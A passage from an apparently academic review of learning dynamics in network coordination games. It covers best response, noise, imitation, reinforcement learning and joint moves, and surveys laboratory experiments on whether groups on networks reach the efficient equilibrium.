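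The runs with equal thresholds are a weak test of whether noise frees play that is stuck. On this network, best response from an even start already ends at the profile with the highest potential, so annealing cannot improve on it. A better test would use K = 3, or K = 4 with moderately varied thresholds and a mean just below 1/2, where best response stops short of the highest potential.

Dall'Asta learns more by looking near the minimal equilibrium, where few players play 1. With K = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, he distinguishes three regimes as the mean threshold rises towards 0.5.

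Up to a mean of about 0.3, cascades occur, and a small disturbance is enough to carry play to a high level of coordination.

Just above that, for example at a mean of 0.32, the poor equilibria withstand small disturbances, but play can leave the minimal equilibrium through a series of equilibria with rising potential. This route is easy to miss because most equilibria with slightly more players choosing 1 have a lower potential than the minimal one. Dall'Asta found it by giving extra weight to high-potential equilibria in his count. Best response gets stuck mainly because there are so many poor equilibria, while simulated logit play escapes even in large populations.

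At higher means, such as 0.45, he found no such route. Every way of switching a few players to 1 seems to lower the potential, so the minimal equilibrium is metastable. Noise will eventually move play away from it, but this may take a very long time.

Dall'Asta describes this last change as the minimal equilibrium becoming a local maximum of the potential. Strictly, every equilibrium is already a local maximum, because no single switch raises V. He means a maximum over a wider neighbourhood that includes other equilibria with slightly more players on 1.

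The middle regime disappears when all thresholds are equal. Suppose a small group of s players is on 1 and everyone else is on 0. Small groups on a random network rarely contain more than one closed loop, so they have at most s internal links, and the potential V is at most s(1 − θK). Once θ is above 1/K, any such group lowers the potential, so the minimal equilibrium becomes metastable at the same threshold where cascades stop. When thresholds vary, clusters of players with low thresholds can raise the potential even though the average player would lower it. At a mean of 0.32, about 24 per cent of players have thresholds below 1/4, which is low enough for such clusters.

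All three regimes describe play that starts with few players on 1. If play instead starts evenly split, with the same spread, Dall'Asta's equations predict nearly full coordination at a mean of 0.45.

### How long escape takes

If players need more time to escape an equilibrium than they have, the long-run distribution is little help in predicting what they do. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, made this point about models in which players occasionally experiment. He found that history largely determines play in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but that mistakes can decide the outcome when players interact with a few neighbours.

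In a fully connected population of 100 with θ = 0.35, a player prefers action 1 only if at least 35 of the other 99 play it. If everyone starts on action 0 and each player independently errs 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 35 or more err in the same round is about one in 10²⁰.

On a ring where each player is linked to the two nearest on either side (K = 4), the first player to switch to 1 by mistake lowers the potential V by 1.4. A second player who switches next to her lowers it by another 0.4. The third has two neighbours on 1 and raises V by 0.6, as does everyone who later joins at the edge of the group. V therefore falls by only 1.8 before it starts to rise, however many players the ring has. A larger ring also has more places for the first group to form.

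Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem about the logit rule. The theorem estimates how long it takes for everyone to play the risk-dominant action from the least favourable start. When mistakes are rare, the logarithm of that time is approximately β times the smallest dip in the potential V that play cannot avoid. One finds this dip by looking for the order of joining in which V falls least, and it is enough to consider orders in which nobody drops back to 0. One must also check every group that could be left on 0 after all the others have joined, since the slowest group determines the total time.

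Their results for four kinds of network, when action 1 is risk-dominant but its advantage is not too large, are as follows:

| Network | How the dip depends on the population size N |
|---|---|
| Ring, grid or similar, with short links only | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Grid with a few random links, long ones rare | Grows at least as fast as log N / log log N |
| Grid with a few random links, long ones common | Grows at least in proportion to N |
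| Random regular graph with θK above 1 | Grows at least in proportion to N |

When the dip in V is proportional to N, the waiting time grows exponentially with N. On a random regular graph with K = 4 and θ = 0.35, the first joiner lowers V by 1.4, as on the ring, and the second lowers it by 0.4. But neighbours on a random graph rarely share a neighbour, so the third joiner usually has only one neighbour playing 1 and also lowers V by 0.4, as do most later joiners. V recovers only after a fixed share of the network has joined.

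Players on this network have as few neighbours as those on the ring, so having few neighbours is not enough for quick escape. Montanari and Saberi conclude that the key property is whether groups can form with few links to the outside, rather than the number of neighbours or links.

On a square grid, escape works by what physicists call nucleation. If a player needs two neighbours on 1 to switch to 1, a rectangle of 1s surrounded by 0s does not grow under best response. But if one player beside its edge switches by mistake, the players next to her along that edge each have two neighbours on 1, and the whole row can follow. Mistakes can also shrink the rectangle, but a large enough rectangle grows faster than it shrinks. The size required for this does not depend on the number of players. Small, densely linked groups can still delay the last stage of this spread when long links are rare.

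Spirin and colleagues found that action 1 can take over a large grid from a random start even if no player makes a mistake. Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993) shows that a single player on 1 can be enough when θ is below 1/4. She switches to 0 only if her turn comes before that of any of her four neighbours, which has probability 1/5. Otherwise a neighbour joins her, and action 1 spreads to everyone.

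### When mistakes are common

Montanari and Saberi's exponential waiting times hold when noise is very low. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, study higher noise and find waiting times that stay below a fixed limit on every network. In their model, two neighbours get 1 + α each if both use an innovation, 1 each if both keep the old technology, and nothing if they differ. The threshold is θ = 1/(2 + α), so an innovation twice as good as the old technology has θ = 1/3. Everyone starts with the old technology, and the waiting time is how long it takes for half the population to switch.

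The proof tracks ρ, the share of all players on 1, rather than individual players. On a network where everybody has K neighbours, the average share of a player's neighbours on 1 also equals ρ. Each player chooses 1 with a probability that depends on their own share, so the expected change in ρ depends only on the distribution of these shares. If ρ is expected to rise even under the least favourable distribution with average ρ, it is expected to rise on every such network.

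If K = 4, θ = 0.35 and half the players are on 1, the least favourable distribution when mistakes are fairly rare gives two thirds of the players one neighbour on 1 each and the other third four each. One such neighbour is too few to get most players to choose 1, while four is more than they need. Nearly all the players with four choose 1, so for at least half the population to choose 1, those with one such neighbour must do so at least a quarter of the time. By the logit formula, this requires a player with no neighbours on 1 to choose it by mistake at least 2.1 per cent of the time.

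For K = 3 at the same threshold, the required rate is only about one in two million, because a player with one neighbour on 1 is nearly indifferent. Noise therefore reverses the ranking of the two networks. Under best response, only K = 4 reaches the best equilibrium from an even start. A small amount of noise guarantees escape from all 0 for K = 3, while escape for K = 4 requires fairly common mistakes.

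Kreindler and Young also bound how long escape takes. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, escape is fast if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff gain α is above 0.83, equivalent to a threshold below about 0.353. For θ = 0.35 and a 5 per cent error rate, their formula gives an average wait of at most about 18 turns per player for both K = 3 and K = 4. On networks where the number of neighbours varies, they measure adoption by the share of links that lead to adopters. They predict wide adoption within seven months on any network if the innovation is twice as good as the old technology and people review their choice weekly and initially err one time in ten.

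These limits do not contradict Montanari and Saberi's theorem, which describes what happens on a given network as the error rate approaches zero. Kreindler and Young's general bound is at least 2 divided by the initial error rate, so it becomes useless as that rate approaches zero. When mistakes are frequent, players continue to err after the population has switched, so a large majority plays 1 but play never settles into an equilibrium. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) extends this work with another bound that does not depend on the network's structure.

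### Remembering past play

In fictitious play, each player counts how often each neighbour has chosen each action and best responds to those frequencies. If she believes that neighbour j plays 1 with probability pⱼ, she chooses 1 when the sum of the pⱼ is at least θk. Her initial belief has the same weight as w rounds of observation.

This rule cannot remove the traps, because play can settle on a profile only if it is a Nash equilibrium, and it can stay at any equilibrium in pure actions. Memory affects only which equilibrium play reaches and how fast. Dall'Asta tested w = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000 on random regular graphs of 10,000 players with K = 4, where players applied the logit rule with β = 10 to their beliefs. As under best response, play either rose quickly to full coordination or stayed at a low level, depending on the share of players who started on 1. Play became trapped more easily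 as w increased.

Suppose a player with θ = 0.35 initially believes that all four neighbours play 0, and all four then switch to 1 and stay there. With w = 1, her beliefs rise to 1/2 after one round, and she is ready to join. With w = 10,000, she needs nearly 5,400 rounds. Memory also reduces the effect of mistakes that could move play out of a worse equilibrium, since a neighbour's single mistake hardly changes a long record.

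Reinforcement learning relies on remembered payoffs. In Dall'Asta's version, a player keeps a score for each of her two actions. Every round, she multiplies both scores by 1 − α, where α is now the rate of forgetting, and adds to each the payoff its action would have earned. She then uses the logit rule to choose an action based on the scores. This requires her to know the payoff she would have received from the action she did not take.

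If payoffs stay the same, each score approaches the payoff divided by α. With α = 0.01, the scores then differ by a hundred times as much as the payoffs, so a player with a long memory makes far fewer mistakes than you would expect from β alone. In simulations with β = 10, α = 0.01 and under 1 per cent of players starting on 1, play reached the best equilibrium only at thresholds where cascades occur, much as it did under best response.

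When α = 1, players forget everything before the last round, and the rule becomes logit response. Dall'Asta expects such players to reach the best equilibrium whenever the mean threshold is below 0.5. Stochastic stability supports this in the long run, but Montanari and Saberi's result suggests that reaching that equilibrium on a large random network could take impractically long when β is high.

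Dall'Asta also varied the number of rounds, B, that players sample before they update their scores. At β = 1, small batches let play escape at a much wider range of thresholds than large ones. Suppose each of a player's four neighbours chooses 1 with probability 5 per cent. In a single round there is a 1.4 per cent chance that two or more do, which makes action 1 look better than it is on average. Over 100 rounds, the average number choosing 1 is very close to 0.2, so she is almost never misled. A player who samples fewer rounds is therefore more likely to start a change that benefits everyone. This advantage of small batches disappears as thresholds become more varied.

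### Copying successful neighbours

Imitation requires less calculation than best response, because a player only needs to see what her neighbours do and earn. How she uses that information greatly affects the outcome. Raducha and San Miguel compared best response with two imitation rules on random regular graphs.

Under the replicator rule, a player compares herself with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earns more, copies her with a probability proportional to the difference. Like best response, this rule led to the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the two actions were equally good, every run from K = 5 upwards reached full agreement, including at the odd degrees where best response sometimes gets stuck.

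Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating each neighbour as an average member of the population. This kind of imitation then leads all players to 0 or all to 1, depending on the payoffs and the starting level. In Dall'Asta's game, the average payoff per neighbour is ρ for a player on 1 and θ for a player on 0. Under this approximation, if half the players start on 1, action 1 spreads exactly when θ is below 1/2.

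Under unconditional imitation, a player copies her most successful neighbour whenever that neighbour earns more than she does. When the two actions were equally good, this rule performed worse than best response. Among 1,000 players, some runs reached agreement at a degree of K = 15, but others were still stuck at K = 60, and larger populations needed a higher degree to agree. But when one action was better, Raducha and San Miguel found that sparse networks could reach the better equilibrium even where the other action was clearly risk-dominant, which neither best response nor the replicator rule achieved. The advantage shrank as players had more neighbours and vanished on the complete network.

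Unconditional imitation can achieve this because it leads players to accept losses. Let K = 4 and θ = 0.55, so the safe action, 0, pays 2.2. Suppose player A is on 1 and has three neighbours on 1, so she earns 3. Her fourth neighbour, B, is on 0 and may copy A even if B has no other neighbour on 1 and will earn only 1. B will not switch back, because A now earns 4, the most anyone can. B's switch benefits A at B's own expense, which best response rules out. The resulting profile may not be a Nash equilibrium, as Cimini and colleagues point out about imitation in general.

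Players may also see people they don't interact with. In *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021) ran about 1.12 million simulations of players on a ring who copy the best performer they can see and err 1 to 10 per cent of the time. Each simulation had 20 to 60 players and lasted 200,000 rounds. Two players who choose the efficient action get 1 each, and two who choose the safe one get 0.7 each. If they differ, the safe player gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. The efficient action has a threshold of 0.58, so it is not risk-dominant.

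They found that full coordination on the efficient action was less likely when players had more neighbours or met them more often. It was more likely when players could see more of the network or when the population was larger relative to the size of neighbourhoods.

When players copy the most successful player they can see, how far they see can determine whether the efficient action spreads. Suppose three adjacent players choose the efficient action, everyone else plays safe, and each player interacts with one neighbour on each side. The middle player of the three earns 1 per interaction and the two at the ends earn 0.5. The safe player just outside the group earns 0.6. If she sees only her immediate neighbours, the highest earner she sees is a safe player earning 0.7, so she keeps her action. If she sees two places in each direction, she sees the middle player earning 1 and switches to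 the efficient action, and the group grows. With two neighbours on each side, four adjacent players must choose the efficient action before any of them earns more than 0.7, so mistakes are less likely to produce a group successful enough to copy.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no effect of the tie rule or of whether players revise all at once. The tie rule matters far more for best response on a ring, where it can determine whether play freezes.

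### Switching together

In the two triangles, b1 and b2 would both gain by moving to action 1 together, but neither will move first. If neighbours can agree to move together, b1 and b2 no longer get stuck, and pairs can leave the state where everyone plays 0 in the same way.

Joint moves are especially effective with Dall'Asta's payoffs. In an equilibrium, a player on 1 earns at least her safe payoff, so she gains nothing by joining a group that moves to 0. Any group move that benefits all its members must therefore switch players from 0 to 1, so the number of players on 1 can only rise. When K = 3 and θ = 0.35, letting pairs switch together would free many of the players stuck on 0. If two neighbours on 0 each have one neighbour on 1, switching together raises their payoffs from 1.05 to 2.

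Two players do not always gain by leaving all 0 together, though. When K = 4 and θ = 0.35, each would earn only 1, less than the safe 1.4. A group gains only if every member has at least two neighbours inside it, so the group must contain a closed loop. On a large random network, the shortest loop through a typical player has length about log N, and everyone in it would have to agree to switch.

Group moves can also slow the spread of a better action if the old one earns more because more neighbours use it. With Kreindler and Young's payoffs on a square grid and α = 0.5, a block of four players on the innovation earns 3 each, since each has two neighbours in the block. A member who left alone would earn 2, so the block survives under best response. But if all four returned to the old technology together, they would earn 4 each. A group that can act together would therefore abandon the innovation,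 which might otherwise have spread from the block. Once α is above 1, each member of the block earns more than 4, so the group has no reason to return. In 2015 Jonathan Newton and Simon Angus reported this kind of abrupt change in coordination games on networks, and found that local groups acting together can greatly delay efficient coordination as well as speed it up.

### Rules designed to find the efficient equilibrium

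Noise favours the equilibrium with the highest potential, which is not the best one when θ is above 1/2. In 2012 Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young proposed a learning rule that instead favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Each player needs to see only her own payoffs, not the network or anyone else's actions.

Each player remembers an action and the payoff she expects from it. While content, she usually repeats the action but occasionally experiments, and she may adopt a change that raises her payoff. If her payoff falls and stays low without any change on her part, she becomes discontented and tries actions at random. She is more likely to settle when her payoff is high, so players settle more easily into equilibria where they earn more. When experiments are rare, play therefore spends most of its time at the most efficient equilibrium.

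A discontented player does not best-respond to her neighbours' current play, and she may have low payoffs for long periods. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a large population may not find the efficient equilibrium in a reasonable time.

The result also depends on any group of players being able to affect the payoff of somebody outside the group, whatever everyone is doing. Dall'Asta's payoffs do not satisfy this condition. When everyone plays 0, each player receives a fixed safe payoff, so no change by some players can make the others discontented. If the safe action instead pays only when neighbours match, the condition holds on any connected network, because every group has a link to an outsider whose payoff it can change.

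## Laboratory experiments with people on networks

Laboratory experiments can test whether people revise their choices by best response and whether groups on a network get stuck below the efficient equilibrium. Simulations can't show how people revise their choices, because the programmer sets the rule that simulated players follow.

### How closely people follow best response

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96 per cent of choices in a network experiment were best responses to the neighbours' previous choices. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, describe the design, in which 260 people were arranged in rings of 20 and each person had four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue at the same time. A player earned one point for every neighbour who chose the same colour,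 plus P points for choosing her favourite colour, which was red for half the group and blue for the rest. She saw her neighbours' last choices, but she didn't know the shape of the network or anyone else's payoffs.

Mäs and Helbing deliberately withheld this information so that people would have little to go on except best response. The 96 per cent figure therefore shows that people can follow the rule, but not that they would choose it if they knew more.

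Players made mistakes less often when they stood to lose more. Mäs and Helbing fitted the logit rule to the choices and estimated β at 1.5. In their game, each extra neighbour on a colour raises that colour's advantage by two points, rather than one as in Dall'Asta's formula, so the estimate corresponds to β = 3 in his game. At that value, a player with K = 4, θ = 0.35 and one neighbour on 1 would choose 1 by mistake about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent at β = 10, the value in several of Dall'Asta's simulations. The exact figure would depend on the stakes, but people seem to make mistakes with small losses much more often than his simulated players do.

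Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a similar rate of best response without a network. They used 12 groups of 20 players, in which each player's payoff depended on the choices of everyone else in the group. Some players favoured action a and others favoured b. Across 200 rounds, more than 92 per cent of choices were best responses.

The mistakes clustered in time and varied with players' preferences. Someone who had just departed from best response did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for other players. When a was the best response, players who favoured b departed from it 18 to 35 per cent of the time, while those who favoured a did so 1 to 7 per cent of the time. Some players said afterwards that they had meant to signal unhappiness with the current outcome. Mäs and Nax, by contrast,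 found little clustering of mistakes in time.

The studies also disagree about how payoffs affect mistakes. Lim and Neary report that mistakes depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the mistake, which conflicts with the logit rule. Their design makes this hard to establish because the two payoffs always move in opposite directions. When more people choose a, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls. The effect of the best-response payoff is also clear in only one of their three games.

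A high overall rate of best response can be misleading too. Once a group has settled, a player who repeats her last choice is best-responding, whatever her reasons. Cases where best response requires a switch are more informative.

In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) ran four sessions with 20 people each, and every player had five neighbours. Matching on the efficient action paid 5 each and matching on the safe one paid 3. When two neighbours differed, the player on the safe action got 4 and the other got 1. The threshold is therefore 2/3, so a player needs at least four of her five neighbours on the efficient action for it to be her best response.

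Their estimates for early rounds on a random network, when it was the first network people played on, imply the following:

| Last choice | Neighbours on the efficient action | Best response | Estimated chance of choosing the efficient action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 3 | Safe | 84% |
| Safe | 3 | Safe | 36% |
| Safe | 4 | Efficient | 48% |

People were slow to change their actions and often chose the efficient action without enough support. Antonioni and colleagues reject pure best response as a description of their players.

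People also abandon best response when it keeps them from coordinating. In seven of Mäs and Helbing's groups, every player's neighbours all had the opposite favourite colour. If all players start with their favourite and then best-respond simultaneously, they all switch colours every round. With a bonus of P = 1, the logit model predicted that this would continue throughout the experiment, but all three groups with that bonus soon stopped switching and agreed on one colour.

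### A thinly supported equilibrium in the laboratory

Mäs and Helbing's other six groups come closest to testing the effect of thin support. Favourite colours alternated around the ring, and each player's neighbours were the two nearest people on each side, so two of her four neighbours shared her favourite. If all players choose their favourites, each has a support of 2, and the profile is an equilibrium with both of the experiment's bonuses.

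With P = 1, the threshold for a player's favourite colour is 0.375, so each player needs two neighbours on her favourite colour. She has exactly two, so she would switch if she lost either one. With P = 3, the threshold is 0.125 and she needs only one, so she could lose one of the two without switching.

All three groups with P = 1 left this equilibrium early and agreed on a single colour, which they kept until the end. All three groups with P = 3 stayed close to the equilibrium for the full 150 rounds. If the bonus made no difference, the chance that the three groups that left would be exactly those with P = 1 is one in 20.

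When P = 1, two mistakes are enough to start the switch to red. If two linked players who favour blue both try red, each then has three neighbours on red, which is enough for her to stay on it. The next player along who favours blue also has three neighbours on red, so she switches too, and the switch to red spreads around the ring.

The groups with P = 1 escaped the kind of equilibrium that Dall'Asta describes because it was thinly supported and worse for everyone than agreeing on a colour. Each player earned 3 in that equilibrium. Once the group agreed on a colour, players who favoured it earned 5 and the rest earned 4. With P = 3, agreement would have raised the payoff from 5 to 7 for half the group and lowered it to 4 for the other half.

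The bonus also changes how many points a mistake loses. At the mixed equilibrium, a player who switches loses one point when P = 1 and three points when P = 3. Under the fitted logit rule, she would make this mistake 18 per cent of the time when P = 1 and 1.1 per cent of the time when P = 3. A group of 20 would then make more than three mistakes per round with P = 1, but only one every four or five rounds with P = 3. Thin support matters here because mistakes lose players few points and because neighbours follow those mistakes.

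In the first round, 78 per cent of people in these groups chose their favourite colour, so the starting choices were not random. Mäs and Helbing simulated best response without mistakes, starting from each group's actual first choices. The largest block of players on one colour in the simulations was smaller than the block people formed with P = 1.

Lim and Neary saw a similar escape in a fully connected group. In their first game, all four groups started near an equilibrium where the 11 players who favoured a chose a and the nine who favoured b chose b. If three of the 11 switched to b, the other eight would want to switch too. They report that play eventually moved to everyone choosing b, which raises payoffs from 0.30 to 0.43 for players who favour a and from 0.28 to 0.67 for those who favour b.

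### Whether groups reach the efficient equilibrium

Most other experiments use a stag hunt in which one action is efficient and the other is risk-dominant. *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) compared separate groups of three with a circle of eight, where each player had one neighbour on each side. The groups of three quickly coordinated on the efficient equilibrium, while players on the circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one.

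Players had two neighbours both in the group of three and on the circle of eight. Since the safe action was risk-dominant, a player presumably preferred the efficient action only if both neighbours chose it. A single player on the safe action would therefore give both her neighbours a reason to switch to it. If each player has an 80 per cent chance of starting with the efficient action, the chance that all of them do is 51 per cent in the group of three and 17 per cent on the circle of eight.

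Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2002), in *Conventions and local interaction structures*, extended the design to 16 players. Players who each had four neighbours chose the efficient action less often on a lattice (a regular grid) than on a circle. On the circle, the number of neighbours had no effect in the long run. Players knew how many neighbours they had, but nothing else about the network.

Other experiments found much more efficient play. Antonioni and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandra Cassar (2007) with 18 players, an average of four neighbours and about 80 rounds. Its payoffs are equivalent to theirs, so θ is again 2/3. Cassar compared rings, random networks and Watts-Strogatz (small-world) networks. In most runs, many people chose the efficient action at the start and everyone chose it by the end. In a 2012 experiment by Frey, Corten and Buskens with groups of six,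 most groups also reached the efficient equilibrium, whatever the network's shape. Most players in that experiment could see everyone's position and choices.

Antonioni and colleagues compared a random network with a cliquish one made up of four groups of five, in which each person was linked to everyone else in their group and to one outsider. Play on each network lasted 30 rounds, and players saw only their own payoff and how many of their neighbours had chosen each action. About 85 per cent of players chose the efficient action in the first round, and average play approached full coordination on both networks.

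Of the eight cliquish networks, four ended with every clique on the efficient action and two with some cliques on each action. In the remaining two, some cliques settled on the efficient action while others did not settle on either. In a mixed outcome, a player on the efficient action needs four neighbours choosing the same action, and has exactly four if her outside neighbour plays safe. A player in a clique on the safe action needs only two such neighbours and has at least four.

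People did better than simulated best response. Antonioni and colleagues report that, from the same starting share of 85 per cent on the efficient action, most simulated random networks ended with everyone on the safe action. They also report that 92 per cent of simulations reached the efficient equilibrium from a lower starting share, 80 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with this result. A rough calculation shows why a high starting share may not be enough. If each neighbour plays the efficient action with probability 0.85, the chance that at least four of five do is 83.5 per cent, so the share on the efficient action tends to fall slightly.

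Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, used payoffs very close to Dall'Asta's. The safe action pays 50, and the efficient one pays 33.33 for each neighbour who also chooses it. The two actions would pay the same at 1.5 such neighbours, so a player needs at least two, however many neighbours she has. Her threshold is 1.5 divided by her degree, which is 0.75 with two neighbours, 0.5 with three and 0.375 with four. A player with one neighbour can never gain from the efficient action. Each experiment lasted 40 rounds, and people changed positions after every round.

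One of the networks Charness and colleagues used is a triangle with one extra player attached to each of two corners. In the best equilibrium, the three triangle players choose the efficient action and the other two choose the safe one. Each round, the experimenters drew the players from four pools of ten people, who knew the network and their own positions. Three pools mostly played the best equilibrium, and the fourth moved to the equilibrium where everyone chooses the safe action. In the last ten rounds, triangle players chose the efficient action 84 per cent of the time in the first three pools and 11 per cent in the fourth.

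Here each triangle player has exactly the two supporters she needs at the efficient equilibrium, whereas when everyone plays safe she could lose one supporter without switching. Most pools still stayed at the efficient equilibrium.

Another of their networks shows that players respond to more than the support they have. Two players in it depend on the same two neighbours, but one also has a third neighbour, who never chose the efficient action and so could not help her. She still chose the efficient action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the other player.

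In experiments with groups of 20, Charness and colleagues told people the network and their own degree but not their position in it. They ran three groups on each of three networks. On the sparsest network, play moved towards the safe equilibrium. Adding seven links brought play close to the efficient equilibrium, whether or not the links formed triangles.

| Experiment | Players | Rounds | θ | Where play ended |
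|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonioni and colleagues, random | 20 | 30 | 2/3 | Near full efficiency on average |
| Antonioni and colleagues, cliquish | 20 | 30 | 2/3 | 4 of 8 efficient, 2 mixed, 2 unsettled |
| Cassar | 18 | About 80 | 2/3 | Most runs efficient |
| Charness and colleagues, triangle | 5 | 40 | 1.5/k | 3 of 4 pools mostly efficient, 1 safe |
| Charness and colleagues, sparsest | 20 | 40 | 1.5/k | Moving towards safe |
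| Charness and colleagues, seven more links | 20 | 40 | 1.5/k | Close to efficient |

### Why the studies disagree about network structure

Group size does not explain the disagreement. Keser and colleagues' circles of eight ended on the safe action, while most of Cassar's groups of 18 ended on the efficient one.

The number of neighbours may explain part of it, because the number a player needs is rounded up to a whole number. With θ = 2/3, a player with two neighbours needs both of them, one with four needs three, and one with five needs four. If 85 per cent of people start on the efficient action and neighbours choose independently, the chance of having enough is 72 per cent with two neighbours, 89 per cent with four and 84 per cent with five. The efficient action is therefore especially hard to sustain on a circle with one neighbour on each side. But this cannot be the whole explanation,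 because Berninghaus and colleagues found that the number of neighbours made no difference on their circles.

Payoffs affect play in ways that best response does not predict. Antonioni and colleagues describe an experiment by Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer that used three sets of payoffs on a circle of eight players. Unlike Keser and colleagues' players, these groups often reached the efficient equilibrium, though less often when the payoffs made the efficient action riskier. For a player with two neighbours, every threshold between 1/2 and 1 gives the same best responses, so the payoffs must have affected people's first choices or their departures from best response. First choices strongly influenced where these groups ended up, and an imitation rule fitted play on the circle better than best response did.

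The length of play can also affect the result. Charness and colleagues repeated the triangle experiment, but with a 95 per cent chance of playing on the network with the triangle and a 5 per cent chance of playing on one where only the safe equilibrium exists. They found no significant difference from play under certainty by round 20, but by round 40 players were significantly less likely to choose the efficient action. Cassar's groups, however, played for about 80 rounds and still mostly ended on the efficient action, so length does not account for her results.

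The evidence that clustering promotes efficient play is weak. Cassar credited the high clustering of small-world networks for their efficient play, but Antonioni and colleagues consider the differences small and their statistical significance doubtful. Their own two networks had clustering coefficients of 0.6 and 0.15, and they found no difference in efficient play between them. In Charness and colleagues' groups of 20, players with two neighbours chose the efficient action 93 per cent of the time on the clustered network and 88 per cent on the unclustered one, not a significant difference. Clustering seemed to help more in their groups of five, but that comparison is confounded because the efficient equilibrium required three people to coordinate on the clustered network and four on the other.

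Charness and colleagues found that more links help players coordinate on the efficient action. A player in their game always needs two neighbours choosing that action, so extra links reduce the share of her neighbours she needs. Dall'Asta's simulations showed the same benefit when he held the required number of neighbours fixed, but not when he held the required share fixed.

### What a direct test would measure

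None of these experiments reproduces the situation in Dall'Asta's claim. The people in them usually favour the efficient action from the start, whereas his players begin evenly split. People also look ahead, and networks of 20 or fewer leave little room for the large self-supporting groups that stop best-response play on random networks.

Thresholds above 1/2 also make failures harder to interpret. With θ = 2/3, Antonioni and colleagues' simulations of best response on the random network always went from an even start to everyone playing safe. Each player then has five neighbors playing safe and needs only two for safe to remain the best response, so a group that fails in this way is not evidence that thin support stopped play.

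Charness and colleagues changed players' positions every round, which removed another part of the mechanism. Two people can't keep each other on the safe action if they are no longer neighbours in the next round. Players in the groups of 20 had to respond to what people in general were doing, much as the Bayes-Nash calculation assumes.

A direct test would count how many more neighbors share each player's final choice than she needs for it to be her best response. Final choices can include mistakes, so the count should use rounds in which nobody would gain by switching. Researchers could calculate this from existing data that include the network, the payoffs and each person's choices.

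A new experiment could use a random network with K = 3 and θ = 0.35, where simulated best response stops with both actions in use. The computer would assign everyone's first action at random, keep neighbours fixed and let one person revise at a time. In large networks, about 45 per cent of players are marginal after best response, compared with 60 per cent in a typical equilibrium. These benchmarks would need recalculating for small groups, which may reach full agreement more often. With 200 people in ten groups, the standard error of the marginal share would be about 3.5 percentage points if players were independent, and somewhat larger because neighbours influence one another. That should be precise enough to show whether people stop with unusually little support from their neighbours, or with more than in a typical equilibrium.
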